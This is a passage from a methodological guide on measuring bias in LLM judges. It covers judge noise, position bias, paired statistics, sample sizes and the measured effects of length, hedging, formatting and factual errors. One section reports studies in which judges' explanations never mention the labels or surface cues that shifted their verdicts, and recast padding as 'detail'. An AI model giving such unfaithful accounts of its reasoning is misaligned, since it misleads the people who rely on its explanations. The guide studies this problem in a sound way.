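Each version needs a new conversation that includes neither the other version nor any earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores in the prompt lowered judges' ratings on average. The prompt also should not call either version "edited". In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a label stating where a text came from shifted the scores, while the text's actual source had no significant effect.

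### Measuring the judge's own noise

Even at temperature zero, a judge may give the same text different scores. To measure this noise, the analyst sends the judge about 30 of the texts several times without changing anything. Let σ be the standard deviation of repeated scores for one text, τ the standard deviation of the edit's true effect across texts, n the number of texts and m the number of calls for each version. The standard error of the average effect is then

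SE = √[(τ² + 2σ²/m) / n]

The 2 is there because both versions carry noise. With σ = 0.6 and τ = 0.85, for example:

| Texts | Calls per version | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 0.085 |
| 200 | 3 | 1,200 | 0.069 |
| 600 | 1 | 1,200 | 0.049 |

For the same number of calls, scoring new texts reduces the error more than rescoring the same ones, because repetition doesn't reduce the error that comes from variation between texts. Repeating every call is worthwhile when texts are scarce or the claim concerns a few individual cases. In *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction*, Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland (2026) examined an asymmetry in how a language model scored the work of five AI systems, and for two of them could not distinguish it from the scorer's own noise.

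Averaging repeated calls doesn't correct a judge's errors. Sunkavalli found that it made essay grades more stable but no more accurate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeated calls also don't capture the influence of the prompt's wording. An analyst who wants to generalize beyond one prompt has to reword the scoring instruction and run the whole study again, and three wordings still give only a rough estimate of how much wording matters.

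### Scoring separately or side by side

Separate scoring measures how much an attribute changes the score when the judge is given one version at a time, as it would be when grading real answers, while a side-by-side comparison measures which version the judge picks when given both. A judge might score both versions 8 in separate calls and still pick the more confident one in every side-by-side comparison.

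Having a model choose between texts and having it score each one separately can give different results. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) describes an earlier study in which language models chose résumés with women's names more often than equally qualified ones with men's names. The disparity was not apparent when the models scored each résumé separately.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether such disagreements are common. Five models assessed job applications, credit files and emergency patients, with names that signaled race and gender. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked it among four. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that models favored minority applicants in ratings but penalized some of them in rankings. For Black applicants in hiring, the researchers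 found no such reversal. The contrast between ratings and rankings was +0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a reversal as large as the earlier one.

Their rankings also exposed a weakness of showing nearly identical texts together. When the four applications differed only in the name, only in a hobby or only in a neighborhood, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked in an open question what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases, whichever detail varied. A judge comparing an answer with and without "I think" may likewise declare a tie, which would not show that it ignores hedges when it sees one answer at a time. One way around this is to compare each version with the same third answer, in separate requests, and see how often each version wins.

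If the prompt forbids ties, the judge may choose a response by its position. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of models. When they swapped the order of two responses, 55.4% of the verdicts reversed. Random noise can't explain this. If a judge prefers one response with probability p in either order, and its two verdicts are independent, the chance of a reversal is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

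The judge should see every pair in both orders. Suppose the edited version wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. It wins 55% on average, so the judge slightly prefers it. But whichever version comes first wins 70% of the time in one order and 60% in the other, an average of 65%, so position matters more than the edit. Always putting the edited version first would have given a win rate of 70% and overstated the edit's effect.

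Showing the judge two identical copies of a text also measures position bias, because only their positions differ. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) uses such pairs as a baseline. Swapping the order measures only position bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the scores alone cannot identify biases tied to the items themselves, so measuring those biases requires an edit.

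### From score differences to an interval

Suppose a judge has scored 200 answers from 1 to 10, once with their hedges and once without. For each answer, the analyst subtracts the score with hedges from the score without them. The differences average 0.30 and have a standard deviation of 1.2.

1. The standard error is 1.2/√200 = 0.085.
2. The 95% interval is 0.30 ± 1.97 × 0.085, or 0.13 to 0.47. The multiplier 1.97 comes from the t distribution for 200 differences.
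3. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the increase.

The calculation has to use the difference within each pair, not the two sets of scores separately. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2 in each version and a correlation of 0.82 between versions. The variance of the differences is 2² + 2² − 2 × 0.82 × 2 × 2 = 1.44, so their standard deviation is 1.2. An analyst who treated the versions as unrelated groups would calculate a standard error of √(4/200 + 4/200) = 0.20 and an interval from −0.09 to 0.69, which includes zero, so the same data would seem to show no effect.

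Pairing also prevents accidental comparisons of different texts, which happened in part of Vohra and Ravikiran's audit. They tested whether rewording the rating instruction changed the effect of applicants' names. One new wording seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to White applicants. But the schedule for this test had assigned certain names to certain applications, and the applications with Black names were weaker. Under the original wording, they averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared the groups on shared applications, the effect of the wording shrank to −0.01. The same error can enter a judge study if the judge returns an unusable answer for one version of a text and the analyst keeps the other, so the analyst should drop both versions.

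Many judges give whole numbers, so most differences may be zero and the rest 1 or −1. With a few dozen pairs, a sign-flip test is safer than the t distribution. If the edit has no effect, each nonzero difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a program flips the signs at random 10,000 times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

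For pass-or-fail verdicts, only the texts whose verdict changed are informative. McNemar's test measures whether the changes favor one direction more than coin flips would. If five verdicts change, all from fail to pass, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063. With six, it is 0.031, so significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six changes. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), which examines answers to questions about Mexican regulation, applies this minimum to 98 items, where six changes in the same direction amount to a difference of about six percentage points. A smaller observed difference could not have been significant. Changes in both directions weaken the evidence. With 12 verdicts improving and 4 worsening, the p-value is 0.077.

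### How many pairs to collect

The number of pairs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, δ, and the standard deviation of the differences, s. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

With s = 1.2 and δ = 0.2, this gives 283 pairs. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes four times as many, about 1,130. With 200 pairs, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 is about 65%. Researchers can estimate s from the texts in the trial of the editing prompt, since the main study doesn't use them.

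Turned around, the formula gives the minimum detectable effect, which is 2.8 times the standard error. Vohra and Ravikiran report it for each outcome:

| Outcome | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating from 1 to 5 | 0.023 points | 0.064 points |
| Hiring, rank among four, first sample | 0.090 positions | 0.251 positions |
| Hiring, rank among four, enlarged sample | 0.027 positions | 0.074 positions |
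| Triage, rank among four | 0.083 positions | 0.232 positions |

The charitable-aid study had reported a penalty of 0.067 positions for Asian applicants. The first hiring sample would probably have missed an effect of that size, so its null result was only weak evidence against one.

They also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether the analysis would recover them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For planted disparities of 0.05 and 0.10, the intervals included zero. An analyst can do the same by adding 0.2 points to one version's scores in a copy of the data. This tests the statistics but not the edits, because the effect is added directly to the scores and doesn't depend on how the judge responds to the text.

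### Several edits of one text

The calculation for the 200 pairs assumed 200 different source texts. Suppose there were only 50, each with four edits. If one answer is unusually sensitive to tone, all four of its differences will probably be large, so they provide less information than four separate answers would. With c edits per text and a correlation ρ between the differences from one text, the standard error grows by a factor of

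√[1 + (c − 1)ρ]

For c = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 1.58, so the standard error rises from 0.085 to 0.134 and the interval widens to about 0.03 to 0.57. The 200 pairs give only as much precision as 80 independent pairs would.

The simplest remedy is to average the four differences for each source text and analyze the 50 averages. Another is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws source texts at random, with replacement, and keeps all the scores of each text it draws. Sunkavalli resampled whole essays this way 1,000 times. When Vohra and Ravikiran accounted for which applications had appeared together, the widths of their ranking intervals changed by between −87% and +114%, but their conclusions stayed the same.

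More edits can't make up for a narrow choice of texts. The same audit crossed 40 pairs of names with only 12 applications in each domain, and the researchers acknowledge that generalizing to other applications depends on those few.

Scores from several judges can't be counted as independent evidence, because the judges may share errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that panels made from repeated samples add little when the errors are correlated. It is better to report each judge's results separately.

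### Several attributes

A study that tests ten attributes at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if none of them matters and the tests are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. The analyst sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is below 0.05 × i/k, where i is its rank, and declares that result and all those before it significant.

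| Attribute | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Added detail | 0.018 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Bold type | 0.035 | 0.03 | No |
| Politeness | 0.041 | 0.04 | No |
| Typos | 0.600 | 0.05 | No |

Without the correction, four of these made-up results would count as significant. The list has to cover every test the analyst ran, including those for separate judges, instructions and groups of texts.

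Vohra and Ravikiran applied the procedure to 36 contrasts, and none passed. One of them, a rating advantage of 0.047 points for Black applicants in hiring, had a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092, which excludes zero on its own. The researchers describe the advantage as below the threshold, not as zero. That description is fair because the advantage appeared in four of the five models and had the same direction as in the charitable-aid study.

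### Showing that an effect is negligible

A non-significant result may mean only that the study was too small. To claim that an attribute hardly matters, the analyst sets a margin for what counts as negligible and checks whether the data rule out a larger effect. The usual method, two one-sided tests at the 5% level, is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies within the margin.

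Suppose politeness raises a judge's score by 0.05 points on average, with the same standard error of 0.085. The 90% interval is −0.09 to 0.19, so the effect is negligible at a margin of 0.2 but the result is inconclusive at 0.15.

Vohra and Ravikiran settled such a question for hiring by adding more texts to their ranking data. They set the margin at 0.067 positions, the largest ranking disparity in the charitable-aid study. Their first 150 groups of hiring applications ruled out only penalties larger than 0.174 positions for Black applicants. After seeing this estimate, they collected 600 more groups, and the full set ruled out penalties above 0.052. They did not collect more groups for lending or triage, where a penalty of 0.067 has been neither detected nor ruled out.

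An effect can be negligible and still differ from zero. The 95% interval for the rating advantage of 0.047 points just excluded zero, but the equivalence test bounded the advantage at 0.084, inside the margin of 0.090. That margin was the advantage in the charitable-aid study, so the test shows only that the effect in hiring is smaller than the published one. It does not show whether 0.084 points matters to an applicant.

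Texts of known quality can supply a more meaningful margin for a judge. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges gave correct answers an average score of 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32, on a scale from 1 to 5. If removing hedges raised a score by 0.30 on that scale, the effect would be about a fifth of the gap between correct and incorrect answers, which is hard to call negligible. A margin of 0.08 would be a twentieth of that gap. The analyst should choose the margin before seeing any scores.

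### Ceilings and floors

The confident-tone study reports correct and wrong answers separately, to see whether confidence raises the judge's score more in one group. The comparison can mislead if one group starts near the top of the scale. For example, if confidence would add one point to every answer but the scale ends at 10, an answer already scored 10 can't gain the point, and the measured effect will be smaller in the group with more of those answers.

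| | Average before | Average after | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 6.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct answers | 9.5 | 10.0 | 0.5 |

Half of the correct answers might have started at 9 and half at 10, so only the first half had room to rise. The scale's upper limit alone would then make the judge seem to reward confidence twice as much in wrong answers, an apparent interaction (an effect that differs between groups). Economists call this comparison of changes between groups a difference in differences. Lee and Lee (2025) note in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* that applying it to outcomes with a limited range has been problematic.

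A more accurate judge can make this ceiling effect worse. When *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* gave its judges the correct answer to check against, their average rating of correct answers rose from 3.91 to 4.90. An edit could then raise that average by at most 0.10 points, but it could raise the average for wrong answers, which was 1.60, by up to 3.40 points.

As with double rewrites, many top scores are a warning sign. If one group has many, the analyst can repeat the comparison on texts that score further below the maximum. The analyst should select those texts using scores from one call to the judge and compute the effect using scores from a separate call. Otherwise, the selection favors originals that scored low by chance, and their edited versions will tend to score higher even if the edit has no effect.

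*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested whether a ceiling effect could explain why earlier scores lowered the ratings, since a score near the top has more room to fall than to rise. The drops tended to be larger near the maximum score of 5. But the average change away from the maximum was still −0.227 points, with an interval from −0.343 to −0.098, so the ceiling does not fully explain the drops.

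A statistical alternative is a Tobit model, which treats a score of 10 as "10 or more" and estimates the effect on an underlying value that can exceed 10. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used one on survey answers from people and found no evidence that ceilings had hidden an effect. The model assumes the underlying values follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve. If nearly every correct answer has a 10, the estimate comes mostly from that assumption.

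Judges' scores often cluster near the top of the scale, so a scale with more room there is better than a correction afterwards. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found this compression, with frequent ties, and proposes averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If a judge gives 9 a probability of 60% and 10 a probability of 40%, the weighted score is 9.4. This separates many tied texts, but the weighted score still can't exceed 10.

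Even without a ceiling, an interaction can depend on the units. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), which does not concern judges, compares a rise in accuracy from 17% to 62% on easy test items with one from 57% to 66% on real data. The first gain was larger in percentage points, in log-odds and as a share of the remaining errors, but the portion of it that failed to carry over to real data was about 80% by the first two measures and 60% by the third. In a judge study, an interaction that disappears in other reasonable units is weak evidence that the judge treats the two groups differently.

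The bottom of the scale causes similar problems, and a judge can create its own floor by rarely using the lowest scores. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far language models encourage one-sided emotional attachment by comparing their replies in treatment and control conversations. Two judges scored the replies. The second rarely gave a 0, so its control average was 1.207, compared with 0.289 for the first. The treatment effect was negative in 8 of 24 comparisons under the second judge but in only 1 under the first. *CoMPASS* attributes this to a floor effect, in which the higher control scores shrank or reversed the treatment effect wherever the control average had been lowest. The floor probably arose because the second judge applied one clause of the grading instructions too widely. Both judges ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98), so *CoMPASS* stands by the ranking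 but treats the effect sizes as specific to the first judge.

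## Measured effects of length, tone and formatting

### Adding length without content

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early padding test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. The GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 judges each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while the GPT-4 judge preferred it in 2. The padding repeats the answer, so the test may measure whether a judge notices repetition more than whether it rewards length.

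In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length, adding elaboration but no new facts. Five judges then chose between the two versions or declared a tie. The net preference for longer answers, meaning their share of verdicts minus the share for shorter ones, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

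With 50 pairs, only the first two results are clearly more than chance. Claude chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, which would be significant only if the other 44 verdicts were all ties. Flash's result has a p-value of about 0.12 if there were no ties, and lower if there were many. The two Gemini judges may have favored the longer answers for their style as well as their length, because a Gemini model had expanded them, but that can't explain Llama's preference.

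An earlier version of this analysis counted how often the judge chose the first answer rather than how often it chose the longer one, although the longer answer came first in only 34 of the 50 pairs. Soumik corrected the calculation, but one of the paper's main claims is still that all the judges prefer concise answers, which contradicts the corrected values.

As a control, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version was more complete. All five judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. The judges that didn't favor padding therefore don't simply prefer short answers, although the shortened answers may also have lost because they stopped early and looked unfinished.

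Padding also affects the verdicts of smaller judges. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare pairs of summaries. In most experiments, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should win on content. Adding redundant text to one summary raised its share of the verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points. When the prompt listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria, the increase was 9 to 14 points, even though padding makes a summary less concise.

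Ties may explain part of that difference, because padding can turn a tie into a win. The judges almost never declared a tie between equivalent summaries with the plain prompt, but they did so for roughly 71% to 84% of pairs with the list of criteria. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the smallest increases could be noise.

### The conflict over verbosity bias

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether length still affects judges' scores. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments and found a verbosity bias below 0.011 for every judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the smallest judge it tested, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

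The two numbers measure different things:

| | Norman and colleagues | *When the Judge Changes* |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Correlation between the difference in length and the verdict | A rate of "verbosity bias" under padding |
| Edit | None | One fixed, innocuous string of padding |
| Texts | 2,391 pairs of existing answers from MT-Bench | LLMBar, whose 419 pairs include attractive but wrong answers |
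| Result | 0.0004 to 0.0103 | 0.547 down to about 0.13 |

The choice of judges can't be the whole explanation. All five of Soumik's judges also took part in the audit, and their results there bear no resemblance to their reactions to expanded answers:

| Judge | Correlation in the audit | Net preference for the expanded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
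| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

One reason is that existing answers differ in much more than length. If one answer is correct and the other is wrong, a judge's slight preference for length rarely decides the verdict. The two answers in each of Soumik's pairs have nearly the same content, so a slight preference can decide almost every verdict. The edited pairs show that the preference exists, but they overstate how often it would change the verdict in an ordinary comparison.

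Still, the audit's correlations are smaller than this explanation predicts. Chen and colleagues found that surface features alone predict 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, and the audited judges matched 79% to 85% of the votes that weren't ties. If length is one of those features, even a judge that scores only quality should show some correlation with it. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.02 in either direction, yet none of the 21 values is above 0.0103. The judges evaluated the same pairs and often agreed, so the 21 results aren't independent, but such uniformly small values are still surprising.

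The calculation itself might be responsible. The audit showed each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge always chooses the longer answer, and A is 100 words longer than B:

1. With A first, the length difference (first minus second) is +100 and A wins, recorded as +1.
2. With B first, the length difference is −100 and A wins again.
3. If the second verdict is recorded by position, it is −1 because the first answer lost. Length and verdict then agree in both orders, and the correlation is 1.
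4. If the second verdict is recorded as "A wins", it is +1. The two orders then cancel, and the correlation is 0 for a judge that cares about nothing but length.

This is only a possibility, because Norman and colleagues' definition doesn't specify how they recorded the swapped verdicts. They plan to release every verdict, which would let others check. They also contrast their result with the 20% to 40% of variance that earlier studies attributed to length, but the units differ, since a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25% of the variance.

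The padding result is also ambiguous, because *When the Judge Changes* doesn't explain which answer received the padding or how the researchers calculated the rate. If 0.13 is the share of verdicts that changed, padding affected the MiniMax judges about as much as swapping the order of the answers, which changed 12% to 15% of their verdicts. Some of those changes could go against the padded answer. If 0.13 is instead the share of pairs that the padded answer won, the MiniMax judges were biased against padding. The highest figure, 0.547, comes from a judge that chose the right answer only 46% of the time, so almost any edit might change its verdicts.

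Chen and colleagues accept the audit's figure uncritically and compare it with a dataset in which a rule based only on response length reproduced the labels better than the judge did. They conclude that the length bias is in the labels, not the judge. That may be right for the dataset, but the audit can't establish that judges ignore length, because it didn't change the length of any response. Norman and colleagues themselves warn against generalizing beyond their one prompt and one definition. Their recommendation to stop emphasizing verbosity bias under standard pairwise prompts is therefore premature.

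A design from work on reward models could show how often length decides a judge's verdict in realistic comparisons. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) change the length of one response in an existing pair while keeping its meaning, then check whether the reward model's preference reverses. They repeat this with several versions and call the pair length-biased if more than half of the comparisons reverse. A test of a judge would need stricter edits, because their methods for changing length include changes of format, which can affect a verdict by themselves. It would also need a paraphrase baseline.

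### Expressions of confidence and doubt

Judges tend to penalize expressions of doubt, even when the doubt has no bearing on whether the answer is correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark for testing how epistemic markers, phrases that express how sure the writer is, affect both scoring and pairwise judges. All the judges tested, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers with these markers, especially markers of doubt.

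Expressions of *certainty* apparently lowered the judges' assessments too, but by less. Deleting "I think" and adding "definitely" may therefore have opposite effects, so it makes sense to study them separately, as in the confident-tone specification. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared confident and less confident versions of research papers without separating the two kinds of edit, but most of the difference in hedging between their versions came from hedges they had added.

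Tapwal and colleagues rewrote one of two equivalent summaries to sound more assertive without changing its facts. This raised that summary's share of the verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points with the plain prompt and by 8 to 14 with the list of criteria. The result need not contradict EMBER, because a rewrite can sound more assertive by dropping hedges, without adding any explicit claim of certainty. The two studies also used different judges and different kinds of text. Tapwal and colleagues don't report checking for other changes, and an assertive rewrite can easily strengthen a claim as well as its tone.

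*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how explanations affect trust, offers a better design for separating these effects. It uses three versions of each text:

| Version | Typical words |
|---|---|
| Hedged | "might", "possibly", "seems" |
| Neutral | "likely", "suggests" |
| Confident | "definitely", "obvious", "without doubt" |

The researchers changed only these words, assigned the versions at random regardless of whether the explanation contained an error, and checked that the edits had not also changed features such as length. In a judge study, comparing scores for the hedged and neutral versions would measure the penalty for doubt, and comparing the neutral and confident versions would measure any reward for certainty. However, replacing "may" with "definitely" can turn a justified claim into an overclaim, and a judge that is supposed to check claims against evidence should react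 to that.

### Lists, bold type and headings

Formatting had the largest effects in Soumik's study. Judges compared answers written in markdown (markup for headings, bold type and bullet points) with plain prose that had the same content, on 50 topics and in both orders.

| Judge | Net preference for markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
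| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

If there were no ties, +0.76 would mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 88% of the time. Claude showed no preference for longer answers but strongly preferred formatted ones, so a judge unaffected by one surface attribute may still be affected by another.

Soumik calls formatting the dominant bias, but the ranking depends on how strong each edit was, and there is no common unit for comparing a fully formatted answer with one that is 2.8 times as long. A single bold heading might have much less effect than a full reformatting, and an expansion to five times the length might have a larger effect. The experiment also can't identify which markdown element raised the judges' scores, because it didn't test headings, bold type and lists separately.

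Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict lowered the preference for markdown from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. When the prompt also included a scoring rubric and the judge saw the answers in both orders, the preference was +0.74 for Gemini, almost the same as without any of these changes, and +0.73 for Claude, slightly higher. A list of criteria also made Tapwal and colleagues' judges more susceptible to padding, so a more elaborate prompt doesn't reliably reduce these biases. If formatting isn't supposed to count, removing it from all the answers before judging, as Soumik suggests, is more reliable.

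### When a surface effect is a fault

People may also find formatted answers easier to read, so a judge that prefers them could be predicting human preferences correctly. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. The human figure is imprecise, so the judge at 73% might not differ from people, but a rate of 97% is hard to explain as human taste.

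Bharadwaj and colleagues collected more human votes, and their edited pairs covered length, structure, jargon and vagueness as well as flattery. The most precise published figures are for the four reward models in the study, not its three language-model judges:

| Attribute | Reward models chose the version with more of it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | About as often |
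| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The reward models matched human preferences on structure but favored jargon more than twice as often as people did. Comparing the models' rates with 50% instead of with the human votes would have made structure look like the worst fault and jargon like no fault. A rate of 50% is the right standard only if readers are indifferent to the attribute.

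These people liked structure much more than Soumik's two annotators liked markdown. The edits may explain this, because an instruction to make an answer "more structured" lets a model reorganize the content as well as format it. The published prompt for removing structure is also the same as the one for removing flattery, and it doesn't mention structure. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers did use that prompt, the versions meant to have less structure may have kept their lists.

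The judges' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The judges also chose flattering answers more often than people did, whereas the reward models chose them slightly less often. An analyst who tested only the reward models would have missed this bias in the judges.

Choosing an attribute as often as people do doesn't mean choosing it in the same cases. The reward models' overall rate for flattery was close to the human one, but their choices differed from the majority vote on 40.6% of the pairs. Some of this disagreement comes from the people. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, after dropping ties and full splits. If u is the share of unanimous votes,

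agreement = u + (1 − u) × 2/3, so u = 3 × agreement − 2

Agreement was 71.9% for length and 85.7% for vagueness, so the voters were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs. A different group of three people could easily have produced a different majority on many of the length pairs. The average human preference of 33.7% is more reliable than the individual votes because it combines many pairs. Another weakness is that the researchers cast the vagueness votes themselves and knew what they were testing.

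Human preference, the standard CEBaB uses, is also the wrong standard for some judges, such as those that grade correctness. Chen and colleagues point out that the same edit can be irrelevant under one criterion and decisive under another. A change from casual to formal style, for example, should affect the score from a judge of tone but not from a judge that checks whether a claim fits its evidence.

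### Do judges mention what moved them?

A judge's explanation for preferring a padded answer could cite the answer's length or its "detail". Tapwal and colleagues measured how often explanations matched the edit, for instance by describing padding as detail or an assertive tone as precision.

| Prompt | Explanations matching the padding | Explanations matching the assertive tone |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30–55% | 48–67% |
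| List of criteria | 48–70% | 50–70% |
| Evidence first, then scores | 15–26% | 18–26% |

These figures don't show that the judges' explanations disclosed the influence. Calling padding "detail" presents a surface attribute as a merit, and a reader of the explanation would assume that the answer contained more information. We also don't know how many explanations would have praised detail without padding. If half would have, we could learn very little from a rate of 55%. Tapwal and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures of explanations depend on the scoring software and still need checking by people.

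With the third prompt, the judge first writes notes with quotations, which it can't change afterwards, and then scores the summaries from those notes alone. Padding and assertive tone then shifted the verdicts by at most 2 percentage points. But the judges declared 82% to 94% of equivalent summaries equal. A judge that always declared a tie would show no shift either, so this method also needs testing on summaries that differ in quality.

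Checking whether a judge acknowledges an influence is easier when the influence is a label. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented dates and sources to otherwise unchanged responses and then swapped them. On LitBench, a creative-writing dataset, labeling a response as new (2025) instead of old (1950) shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points and Gemini's by 4. The judges' justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested more judges and added social cues. It found that judges occasionally acknowledged the cues on factual questions but very rarely did so on creative writing, where the cues shifted verdicts by large amounts.

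A label such as "1950" has few synonyms, whereas a judge can refer to length as depth, thoroughness or completeness. The analyst should therefore list such terms in advance and compare how often they appear in explanations of the original and edited versions. If removing hedges raises the average score but the explanations mention confidence, clarity or precision no more often, they do not reveal the edit's influence on the score. The scores and explanations should come from the same runs, because asking a judge to reason before its verdict can change the effect, as it did with markdown.

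## Measured effects of factual errors and overclaims

A judge's score should usually stay the same when an editor pads an answer or adds bold type, but it should fall when the editor replaces a safe dose with a dangerous one. A judge that gives the same score after the dose change has missed an error.

### Which edits should change the verdict

How a judge should react to an edit depends on the criterion, so Chen and colleagues fix one criterion and sort edits by whether they change the *correct* verdict. Suppose a trial in people over 60 supports the sentence "This drug may lower blood pressure in people over 60."

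| Edited sentence | Does the claim fit the evidence? | Is the tone right for a leaflet? |
|---|---|---|
| "In persons over 60, this medication may effect a reduction in blood pressure." | Verdict should stay the same | Verdict may change |
| "This drug may lower blood pressure in people over 16." | Verdict should change | Verdict should stay the same |
| "This drug lowers blood pressure in people over 60." | Verdict should change if the trial left room for doubt | Verdict may change |

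Chen and colleagues then calculate two figures for each judge:

invariance = share of edits that should not change the verdict after which it stays the same

sensitivity = share of edits that should change the verdict after which it changes

Neither invariance nor sensitivity is enough by itself, because a useless judge can get a perfect result on either one. A judge that passes every text has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have the reverse. Both judges average 0.5 across the two measures.

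Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, gave Llama 3 70B a reference answer and had it score edited versions. The model withheld a perfect score from 99% of the answers with a factual error, but also from 87% of those with a harmless edit.

Sensitivity minus the share of verdicts that change after harmless edits is zero for both useless judges and 12 percentage points for Llama 3 on factual errors. But this difference doesn't show what kind of mistakes a judge makes. A judge with an invariance of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.30 gets the same result, 0.25, as one with an invariance of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.65. The first misses most errors, while the second changes 40% of its verdicts after harmless edits. Someone screening for dangerous medical advice might prefer the second judge, while someone grading exams might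 prefer the first.

### Comparing judges at the same invariance

If a judge gives grades, the analyst's choice of pass mark affects how often edits change the verdict. Suppose a judge grades how well each claim fits its evidence from 0 to 10, and the pass mark is 5. An exaggeration that lowers the grade from 6 to 4 changes the verdict, but it wouldn't if the pass mark were 3. A harmless rewording that lowers the grade from 5.1 to 4.9 also changes the verdict. A pass mark in the range where most grades lie tends to give high sensitivity and low invariance, and one near either end of the scale does the opposite.

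Two judges' sensitivities are therefore comparable only at similar invariance, as these made-up figures show:

| | At the judge's usual cut | At a cut with invariance 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Invariance 0.70, sensitivity 0.60 | Sensitivity 0.25 |
| Judge B | Invariance 0.95, sensitivity 0.40 | Sensitivity 0.40 |

At the usual cuts, A seems better at detecting errors. Once both judges are equally steady under harmless edits, B detects more.

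Chen and colleagues asked seven judges for grades and chose a cutoff for each that kept its invariance at 0.90 or higher. This works even for commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. However, the paper doesn't state exactly how the cutoff turns grades into verdicts. It may apply to each grade or to the difference between the two versions' grades. Either way, a judge can lower its grade for an exaggerated claim without the change counting.

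The matching is also only approximate. One judge, GLM-4.7 Flash, used so few different grades that only two cuts were usable. The judges' actual invariance ranged from 0.906 to 0.979, so between 2 and 9 of the 96 harmless edits changed each judge's verdict. The two judges with the lowest sensitivity had the highest invariance, so the comparison is slightly unfair to them.

### Exaggerated scientific claims

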